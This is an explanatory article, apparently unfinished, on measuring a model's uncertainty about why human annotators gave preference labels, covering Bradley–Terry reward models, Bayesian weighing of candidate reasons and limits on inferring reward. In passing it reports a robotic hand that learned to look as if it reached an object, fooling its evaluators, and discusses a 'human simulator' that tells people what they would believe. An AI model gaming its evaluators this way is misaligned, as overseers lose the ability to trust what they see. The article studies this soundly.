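# Measuring a model's uncertainty about why a human gave a label

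## What it means to be unsure why a label was given

Developers of AI chat systems lean heavily on human judgments of quality. In the most common arrangement an annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and the developers use a large number of such marks to shape what the system will write later. Each recorded judgment is a *label*. It carries no explanation. An annotator who prefers answer A may have checked its facts, enjoyed its length, fallen for its confident tone, or clicked without reading either answer. The unobserved cause of a label is its *reason*. (What the annotator would say if somebody asked, the *stated reason*, is a separate thing and can be wrong.)

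The reasons behind labels matter because a system that has learned to write accurate answers behaves differently after training from one that has learned to write long answers, even if every label in the training data fits both. *Label uncertainty* is how unsure a model is about which label a person would give, and *reason uncertainty* is how unsure it is about why a person gave the label they did. A model can easily have one without the other, and most of the standard measuring tools apply only to label uncertainty.

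### From labels to scores

Models are usually trained on labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps: collecting the feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and adjusting the chat system so that its answers score well. A *reward model* takes a question and an answer and returns a number. The training data contains only comparisons between answers, not correct scores, so developers need a rule that connects scores to choices.

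That rule is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction, because only the gap matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, write this as minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labelled pairs.

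*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to train simulated robots and Atari players, and described the learned reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". It also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, so the predicted probability never passes 95%, however large the gap in reward between the clips. This model already allows for two reasons behind a label, either that the person compared the clips on their merits or that they clicked at random. It still combines everything that could count as a merit into one number.

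*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. People immediately assume that the small classes or the liberal arts focus mattered, and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not. The Bradley–Terry formula does not encode that judgment, so every feature on which two options differ starts as an equally plausible cause of the choice.

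### Three questions behind one percentage

A probability of 82% beside answer A could be the probability that A is true, that a person would give A as the label, or that A is the reason this person gave this label.

Researchers already have trouble separating truth from labels. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that people read the same output of a language classifier sometimes as the chance that the model is right and sometimes as the share of annotators who would choose each label. An even split over all the options might mean that nobody should trust the prediction, or it might be a correct forecast that people will disagree.

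Annotators give false labels when something fools them. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand whose trainers judged it from two-dimensional images. It learned to move into their line of sight to an object instead of towards the object, because they could not tell the difference. A model could have predicted those labels almost perfectly while being wrong every time about where the hand was. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about this problem. One program, the "direct translator", answers questions by putting into words what a predictive model has worked out about the world. Another, the "human simulator", gives the answers a person would reach from watching video of the same events. As long as the training examples are simple enough for people to judge correctly, the two programs give identical answers, so the training data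 provides no basis for choosing between them.

A model can be certain which answer is true and which label annotators will give, yet still be unsure why they will give it. Suppose answer A is true and every annotator would choose it. Some may choose it because it is true and others because it is long, and the model can't tell how many have each reason from the two facts it is certain of. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a viewer of a Van Gogh river scene will feel contentment or sadness, giving each 50%. Perhaps half the viewers see a peaceful night and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. Or perhaps every viewer is torn between the two feelings. The forecast is right in both cases. The paper discusses beliefs rather than reasons, but the same problem applies to both,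 because several hidden states of a person could produce the same visible choice.

### Checking a probability against what happened

Established checks exist for confidence about facts and labels. A forecaster is *calibrated* if claims made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. *Expected calibration error* measures how far a forecaster is from this. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that the result depends on how one draws the bins, and that a model can push it towards zero by stating the overall average as its confidence every time.

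The *Brier score*, which is harder to game, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. If the event's real frequency is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest only when p = q. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and its expected value is also best when p = q. Statisticians call such scores *proper*, meaning that no forecaster can expect to gain by reporting anything except its true probabilities.

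All of these measures need a confidence and a way to tell whether the prediction was correct. An answer key shows whether a prediction about a fact was correct, and the recorded label shows whether a predicted label was. There is normally no record of the reason for a label, so there is nothing to compare a model's confidence in a reason with.

### Bayes' rule over reasons

Even without a record, a model can work out how far a label should shift its probabilities. It needs a *candidate list*, meaning the set of possible reasons over which it spreads its probability. Each reason on the list needs a prior probability and a likelihood, the chance that a person moved by that reason would give the label. Bayes' rule then gives

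p(reason | item, label) = p(reason | item) × p(label | reason, item) / p(label | item).

The item is the question with its two answers, and the denominator is the numerator summed over the whole candidate list. Li and colleagues use the same calculation during training to estimate how likely each belief on a list was to have produced an observed choice.

Suppose response A is both more accurate and longer than response B, and the annotator chooses A. The possible reasons are accuracy, length and careless clicking. For illustration, assume that an annotator who judges by accuracy picks A nine times in ten, as does one who judges by length, while a careless annotator picks it half the time.

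| Reason | Prior | Chance of choosing A | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Length | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Careless clicking | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The 0.82 at the bottom of the table is the probability the model gave this label before seeing it. The model was fairly confident and correct, but its posterior over the reasons for the label is close to its prior. Careless clicking became somewhat less probable because a careless annotator was less likely to choose A. The odds of accuracy to length are still five to three because both explanations predicted the label equally well.

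*Entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits how widely the probability is spread across the reasons. It is 0 when one reason has all the probability, 1 when two reasons are equally likely, and 1.58 when three are. The prior in the table has an entropy of 1.49 bits and the posterior 1.37, so the label, which the model had predicted at 82%, removed less than a tenth of the uncertainty about the reason.

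"Careless clicking" is a crude category that covers several different cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates genuine preferences from preferences that people form on the spot, failures of the measuring procedure, and "non-attitudes", where the person has no view but answers anyway. One annotator in the study's data rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify this as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a view about. That seems sensible, but it is an informal judgment about which reason is most probable, made without a record of what the annotator was thinking. Formal methods also have trouble separating the possible reasons. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*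 (2026), a study of choices made by language models, estimates preferences together with imperfections in how they lead to choices, and notes that the two kinds of explanation can trade off against each other.

### Would more data help?

A common division separates *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data could remove, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which no data about the item could remove, such as how a fair coin will land. Baan and colleagues treat doubt about a model's correctness as epistemic and variation in human labels as aleatoric. Uncertainty about the reason for a label fits neither category well. More labels on pairs like the one above would not help separate accuracy from length, but labels on a different kind of pair might help a lot. And if some annotators choose for accuracy and others for length, as happens in real data, knowing the exact proportions still leaves this annotator's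 reason unknown.

The definitions of epistemic uncertainty are not settled. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives a toy example in which two of them conflict. A learner has narrowed the possibilities to two, one that makes an outcome certain and one that makes it impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means how many remain.

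Disagreement is the more useful notion for reasons, and it can be calculated. The entropy of a prediction equals the average entropy under each possibility plus the *mutual information*, which is how much learning the possibility would tell one about the outcome. The 82% forecast has an entropy of 0.68 bits. If the possibilities are reasons, about 0.58 of those bits would remain even after learning the reason, and only 0.10 comes from not knowing it. Li and colleagues show that the mutual information is exactly what a model loses, in average log score per label, by forecasting the pooled frequency of each label instead of forecasting separately for each hidden belief. Training on pairs like this one therefore rewards a model very little for getting the reason right.

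### A pair on which the reasons disagree

Now give the same annotator a new pair, in which the longer response is the inaccurate one. This is a *discriminating pair*, a comparison on which the candidate reasons predict different labels. Assume that whatever drove the first choice drives this one too. An annotator who goes by accuracy chooses the accurate response with probability 0.9, one who goes by length with probability 0.1, and a careless one with probability 0.5. Weighting these by the posterior gives

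0.55 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59.

The forecast has fallen from 82% to 59%, not far from a coin toss, though nothing about the annotator has changed. On the first pair, label uncertainty was low and reason uncertainty was high, but the difference only showed on a different kind of pair. The earlier label raises the forecast for this new pair only from 58%, which the priors alone would have given, to 59%. For another pair of the original kind, it raises the forecast from 82% to 85%. Not knowing the reason now adds 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the label, up from 0.10.

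An ordinary reward model would show even less uncertainty. Fitted to many pairs like the first, it would learn a score gap of about 1.5, which corresponds to 82% under Bradley–Terry, but the gap could be based on accuracy or on length. On a new pair with differences of similar size, where accuracy and length favor different responses, it would give the accurate response an 82% chance of being preferred if it had learned accuracy, and 18% if it had learned length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn more generally that when features of texts are strongly correlated, a reward model may rely on the wrong one and fail once the correlation breaks.

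Length and quality are correlated in practice. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared pieces of AI-written legal work at three levels of quality, which the researchers had induced through prompts. Work at the higher level won 66.9% of the comparisons, but it also tended to be longer. The researchers therefore regenerated the lower-quality outputs to reverse which document was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the altered pairs. Assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of its original advantage over chance was associated with length.

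Yang and colleagues rightly stop short of calling this a length bias. Careful legal analysis covers edge cases, which takes space. A lawyer who reads length as a sign of thoroughness and one who simply likes long memos would both shift towards the longer document, and their labels would look the same.

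## What labels alone cannot settle

Better-chosen comparisons would separate some of these lawyers. A memo padded with repetition should still please a lawyer who likes long memos, but irritate one who took length as a sign of thoroughness. This kind of uncertainty is *removable* because there is a comparison that would distinguish the reasons, even if nobody has collected it yet. Other reasons predict the same labels on every possible comparison, so a model's uncertainty between them will be the same after a million labels. That uncertainty is *irremovable* by labels, although other kinds of evidence may still settle it.

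### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far the problem extends. They divide a person into two parts. The *reward*, R, assigns a value to each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns a reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. Behaviour, which they call the policy π, is the planner applied to the reward:

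p(R) = π.

An observer sees the policy π and wants to know the reward R. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows π in full, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. For an annotator, this means the observer knows which label they would give every possible pair of answers. The reward is what the annotator values in an answer, and the planner is whatever leads from those values to a click. Fully explaining why the annotator gave a label requires both.

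Even complete knowledge of π does not constrain R, because any reward fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The same problem arises with planners that do respond to the reward, for example when an annotator always marks the more accurate of two answers.

| What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses | Label |
|---|---|---|
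| Accurate answers | Picks the answer they value more | The accurate answer |
| Inaccurate answers | Picks the answer they value less | The accurate answer |
| Nothing about either answer | Picks the accurate one out of habit | The accurate answer |

The first row describes a rational annotator with reward R, and the second an anti-rational annotator with reward −R. The two minus signs cancel, and they still cancel if the annotators make mistakes. Put a factor β in front of the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, to represent how reliably a person picks what they value:

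P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

Reversing the sign of β and of every score leaves the product of β and each score unchanged. If one annotator chooses A 90% of the time, so does an annotator with both signs reversed. The same holds for every pair, including pairs that separate accuracy from length.

A system that settled on the second row would try to write the least accurate answers it could. A system that can't tell which row is right has no safe policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

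### Simplicity favours the wrong explanations

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, should arguably rule out the explanation that an annotator wants bad answers and reliably fails to choose them. Armstrong and Mindermann test this argument by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward together as the length of the shortest program that outputs both (their Kolmogorov complexity).

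Applying the planner p to the reward R produces the behaviour π, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than π itself. But a very short program can turn π into a planner and reward that fit it. One such pair combines a planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and uses a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. A third negates that reward and uses a planner that chooses the action with the smallest immediate reward. These "degenerate" pairs are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be, and they reveal nothing about what the person wants.

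A sensible account of a person probably takes a longer program, because it has to specify how far bias moved each decision, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that π does not contain this information, since judgments of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person over time. They offer this part as a conjecture, but the sign flip does not depend on it. A few extra symbols turn a sensible planner and reward (p, R) into (−p, −R), so the true account and its opposite are about equally simple.

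Program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest code, but only if they already knew the true pair. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not make Occam's razor sufficient either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but other degenerate pairs could divide their complexity between the two parts in whatever proportion met the requirement.

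### Knowing how people choose is not enough

Even if the planner is known and the annotator always prefers the outcome with more reward, labels may not determine which action is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example with two actions. The safe action always earns 0. The risky action earns w half the time and −10 the other half. An annotator who compares outcomes will prefer w to 0, and 0 to −10, for any positive w. If w is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so it is better than the safe one. If w is 9, it is worth −0.5, so the safe action is better. The labels would be the same in both cases, even if there were infinitely many of them.

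A less reliable annotator would reveal more, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the differences in reward are. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that if mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of everything that can happen. In the example, an annotator would prefer the safe result to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if w is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. If the annotator also hit the wrong button once in a hundred comparisons, those errors would hide that difference. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data.

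Asking annotators to choose between the two actions, instead of between outcomes, would resolve the uncertainty about w with less effort, because their labels would show which action they thought worth taking. Only a different kind of comparison can remove that uncertainty.

Knox and colleagues suggest that annotators may already be answering that question. In their *regret* model, people judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Such an annotator prefers the gamble even when it loses if w is 11, and prefers the safe action even when the gamble wins if w is 9. Unlimited labels of this kind are always enough to identify a reward that makes the right actions best. The model also predicted real people's choices in a simple delivery game better than the usual assumption that people add up the rewards they see. But it requires annotators who can recognise a good decision,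 and Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is presented in the interface. A preference for a winning gamble may therefore express approval of the decision or pleasure at the result, which support different inferences about w.

Some ambiguities are harmless. If a system only ranks finished answers, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. But adding a constant to every step's reward can do serious harm when the system controls how long a task lasts. Knox and colleagues describe a robot that loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding enough to make every step's reward positive doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but the robot then earns the most by never reaching its goal. Under the general criterion given by Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity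 is acceptable when every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

That criterion applies to one use at a time. Behaviour often determines only the average reward over an action's possible results. If the odds of those results change after training, two reward functions that used to give the same average can give very different ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function learned from such behaviour can then be wrong by any amount.

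### What the annotator believed

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, the same action fits two opposite goals, and neither explanation needs an anti-rational planner. Alice holds a full house, which only an unlikely four of a kind can beat. Bob is playing with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. She acts rationally in both cases, but on different beliefs about Bob's hand.

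People with the same goal can also make opposite choices if their beliefs differ. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a robot crossing a grid towards treasure. A person who wants the robot to arrive quickly will favour a move to the left if they think the grid wraps around, and a move away from the left edge if they think that edge is a dead end. If the person favours the left move, a learner that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, will conclude that the person values the left edge for itself.

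Labels can also depend on what people believe about the AI system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who prefers the cliff route may care about speed, or may trust the car to drive perfectly. If the car learns to take that route but can't drive perfectly, it may go over the edge. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues used priming to change participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed significantly.

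When an annotator marks an answer with an invented citation as the better one, they may not care about citations, or they may care a great deal and have believed this one. The label follows what looked true. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model that appearance explicitly. They describe behaviour by its features, each present to some degree, and suppose that a person assigns a value to each feature. The real worth of a piece of behaviour and the feedback it receives are then two different sums:

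worth = Σ (actual strength of feature × value of feature)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature × value of feature).

Praise for the robotic hand that only seemed to reach its object would then count in favour of really reaching it.

One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns a security vulnerability in code. Suppose, for illustration, that a working program is worth 1 and a vulnerability lowers that value by v. A reviewer who never notices vulnerabilities rates every working program 1, so any value of v fits the ratings equally well. If the reviewer notices the vulnerability in just one working program, they rate it 1 − v, and v can be calculated from that rating. In general, the ambiguity disappears once the reviewer's beliefs across all observations span the combinations of features that behaviour can have.

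In its basic form, the method infers only the person's values. The modeller must already know which features the person cares about, how strongly each behaviour has them, and what the person believes after each observation. The method also assumes that values add up. A mistake about the person's beliefs leads to a mistake about their values. For example, if the modeller wrongly assumes that the reviewer saw the vulnerability, a rating of 1 becomes evidence that the reviewer did not mind it. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has even a list of the features. They prove that a substitute for the true model of beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model could, and they propose building one from large pretrained models, which they regard as speculative.

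Marklund and Van Roy need to know less about what the person believes. They score a clip by its visible rewards plus an estimate of what the person expects to follow, which includes any mistaken beliefs. They prove that if a reward and an estimate together fit all of the person's preferences between clips, the reward is correct. The proof assumes that the person has stable preferences over whole futures and judges each clip by one consistent set of expectations about what comes next. The method covers false beliefs about the future but not about the clip itself, such as when a reviewer misreads the code in front of them.

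Good predictions are weak evidence that a model has correctly inferred what someone believes. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a model predicted which of 24 places an agent was heading for, using separate components for the agent's desires and beliefs. Removing the desire component made the model much less accurate, but removing the belief component made almost no difference, and at several points even improved accuracy slightly. Agents believed, rightly or wrongly, that at most five of the places were closed, so their beliefs seldom affected where they went. A reward model could similarly predict labels very well but be wrong about what annotators believed in the few cases where they were deceived.

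### What assumptions can remove

People constantly infer each other's motives and often agree about them. Since their theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Ordinary reward models already rely on one. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes β as positive, which rules out an annotator who picks what they value less, and few people would object to that exclusion.

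In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored how little one can assume by trying to learn the planner from data. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out planners that change arbitrarily from one task to the next, but it does not rule out a consistently anti-rational planner. To exclude that one, they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the goals in some tasks are known. In tests with simulated agents, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network that stood in for the planner was so imprecise that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning.

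Assuming that people act close to optimally also leaves many realistic ambiguities unresolved. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She may have underestimated the work. A model built on the assumption that people overvalue the short term might instead infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. Neither explanation makes her wildly irrational, so assuming she is close to optimal doesn't rule out either one.

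How accurate must an assumption about people be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a tiny error in the assumed planner can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, if an adversary chooses where to put it. For better-behaved cases they prove a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

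where D measures how far the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's. The constant c is positive if, roughly speaking, making chocolate more rewarding never turns someone who prefers it towards vanilla. Improving the model of the person then steadily tightens the limit on the error. This is a good answer to the worry that every model of human choice is slightly wrong. It does not address ties between explanations, because Hong and colleagues assume from the start that the data would single out one reward if the planner were known.

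With real labels, the choice of assumption can change the conclusion. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Asking the same question twice can identify people who answer at random, but not the annotator in the table's third row, who has no preference and always follows the same habit.

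More varied choices remove much of the ambiguity. With them, we can separate accuracy from length and find the size of w. Given ordinary assumptions about people, we can also tell Alice's two motives apart by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each settles something the other leaves open. They add that most sources from a single environment leave similar gaps, so data from several environments should help more. But no set of choices, however varied, can separate (p, R) from (−p, −R).

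Language models offer another source of assumptions, because they have learned from human writing what people usually want. A language model can assign very low probability to an annotator wanting bad answers. This prior favors one explanation over others that fit the labels equally well, but the labels cannot show whether the prior suits a particular annotator.

### Calibration when the labels cannot decide

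In the earlier example, the reviewer approves working code without noticing its vulnerabilities. One model might give 70% to the reason "would mind a vulnerability but saw none" and 30% to "does not mind vulnerabilities", while a second model gives them 20% and 80%. If the reviewer approves the program nine times in ten under either reason, the first model's forecast is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.9, and the second model's is also 0.9. Both models will get the same Brier score and the same log score on every label this reviewer gives, although the first model's probabilities are a much stronger reason to write secure code.

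Labels can therefore change only the combined probability of reasons that predict the same data. The prior determines how that probability is divided among them. If the two reasons in this example are the only candidates, the entropy over them stays at 0.88 bits however many labels arrive. If a model reported a much lower figure, that would reflect the strength of its prior rather than anything it had learned from the reviewer.

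The 70% can still be read as a frequency, meaning that seven in ten of the reviewers to whom the model gives that figure would mind the vulnerabilities. Checking this requires evidence beyond the original labels, such as which reviewers change their rating when the vulnerabilities are pointed out. But no further choices could distinguish an annotator with reward R from an anti-rational one with reward −R. Any probability split between those two is an assumption, and a model should report it as one.

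## Listing candidate reasons and weighing them

The probabilities a model gives to reasons depend on its list of candidates. In the example of the two responses, someone had to come up with the three reasons on the list (accuracy, length and careless clicking). Researchers now have several ways to generate such lists automatically, and several more to assign probabilities to the reasons on them. They developed most of the weighing methods for stories about people looking for lunch or for a lost object. The same arithmetic works for preference labels, though it is harder to check there.

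### Finding candidates in the data

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for candidate reasons in how paired responses differ. They turn each response into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They then train a *sparse autoencoder* on the differences, a small neural network that must summarise each difference in 32 numbers and rebuild it from them. Only about four of the 32 are allowed to be nonzero on a typical pair, so each number tends to stand for some recurring difference.

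A language model reads five pairs on which one of the numbers is large and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the model's judgments correlate with the number it is meant to describe. The labels are first used in the last step, a logistic regression that estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after controlling for length.

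When used to predict labels across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues also had 5,000 comparisons for which annotators had explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the features active on that pair. It also found a match for 33.3% of them among four features picked at random from the inactive ones, so it was accepting some loose matches. Even so, about two in five explanations matched none of the active features.

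A feature that predicts labels may not be the reason for them, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. In one dataset, responses that stressed sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model that learned that annotators disliked environmental content, rather than digressions, would mark down that content even where it was relevant.

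In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a language model one labelled pair of responses at a time and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They cluster the proposals by similarity and keep one at random from each cluster. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs, voting for one of the responses or marking the principle as irrelevant. Findeis and colleagues drop principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keep the best few as a "constitution". A good constitution lets a language model reconstruct the original labels.

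On small datasets made from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the constitutions often came close to the rules. In a harder test, Findeis and colleagues reversed a set of human labels so that the less popular response was labeled as preferred. Given constitutions written from 65 reversed pairs, the language model GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without a constitution. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a principle's score depends partly on the model that applies it.

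Findeis and colleagues call their compression "non-unique". In the running example, "select the more accurate response" and "select the longer response" would get the same votes. The 10% threshold can also remove a reason that matters. If the code reviewer from the earlier example noticed a vulnerability in only one program in twenty, a principle about vulnerabilities would fall below the threshold, however much the reviewer cared about them.

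Both methods describe responses, so neither is suited to finding reasons that lie in the annotator, such as a misreading or a false belief that a citation is real. With its default settings, the sparse autoencoder method would miss all three reasons in the running example. It would miss accuracy because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, since embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. It would miss length because they control for it, and careless clicking because that isn't a difference between responses.

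### Candidates that people can correct

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model why anyone might choose either option, before looking at what people chose. Their pipeline has five stages:

1. Sample pairs of options, ranging from very similar to very different.
2. Ask a language model for reasons to choose each option.
3. Condense the reasons into a few named dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity for movies.
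4. Ask the language model which option in a pair ranks higher on each dimension, and convert its verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. For each dimension, find the direction in the embedding space that best predicts the scores.

Each embedding has 4,096 numbers. If we use ten named dimensions instead, we only need to estimate ten weights to learn one person's preferences, which is feasible from a handful of choices.

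Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two pre-registered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing movies. Each person made 20 choices. The researchers fitted a model to some of a person's choices and measured how well it predicted one it had not seen. Among the participants who only made choices, about a third of the total, the ten named dimensions beat ten random directions by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on movies.

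The other participants could also correct the model. After each choice, they saw what it had inferred about their preferences on the three dimensions where the options differed most, such as that they liked emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could re-rate it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". Wojtowicz and colleagues compared a model that used these edits with one that used the same named dimensions but ignored the edits. At the end, participants compared the two models' summaries of their preferences on a six-point scale, where positive values favour the model with edits.

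| Group | Accuracy gain, dilemmas | Accuracy gain, movies | Summary preference, dilemmas | Summary preference, movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only (named against random directions) | +8.1 | +6.8 | not analysed | not analysed |
| Keep or remove (edits against no edits) | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Re-rate (edits against no edits) | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

In the keep-or-remove group for movies, participants' edits did not improve prediction (the drop of 0.7 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero), but participants clearly preferred the summaries based on their edits and rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate. The comparison is imperfect because participants judged summaries made with settings fixed in advance, while the accuracy figures come from settings tuned afterwards. Still, participants preferred an account of their own preferences that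 was no better at predicting their choices, so people's approval is weak evidence that a model has found their reasons.

Better prediction is not strong evidence either. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, so Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten directions along which the options vary most. These directions have no names and may not match anything a person would recognise as a reason. The named dimensions predicted better than these on dilemmas but only about equally well on movies, where their advantage is that people can read and dispute them.

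The evidence is weakest for comparisons between AI answers. The pipeline produced 15 dimensions for them, including conciseness, structure and depth, but these captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains. The dimensions also overlapped more than those in the other domains, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test them on people.

All three list-building methods produce weights or rankings, which are easy to mistake for probabilities. Suppose that, in a fitted model, accuracy contributed 2 points to the score gap between two responses and length contributed 0.5. This would mean that both mattered and accuracy mattered more, not that there was an 80% chance that accuracy was the reason and a 20% chance that length was. Weights fitted to a whole dataset can also hide within-label variation, where annotators give the same label for different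 reasons. In one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% of them had the opposite preference.

### Scoring each reason against a choice

To assign probabilities to the candidate reasons, we need to know how likely the observed choice is under each one. *Inverse planning* means working backwards in this way from a person's actions to the beliefs and goals that would have led to them. Researchers used to write the hypotheses and likelihoods by hand, which restricted the method to very simple worlds. In recent systems, a language model supplies both. The system proposes hypotheses, estimates how likely the observed action is under each, updates their probabilities, and discards or replaces the weak ones before moving on to the next action.

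*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested such a system on a simulated person choosing among three restaurants. The person can see at the start that the Chinese restaurant is open, but heads towards the Japanese one, finds it closed, and turns back to eat Chinese food. The natural explanation is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, all starting with equal probability. After the last move, the system gave the natural explanation a probability of 48.4%, while GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the system's figure fell to 0.3%.

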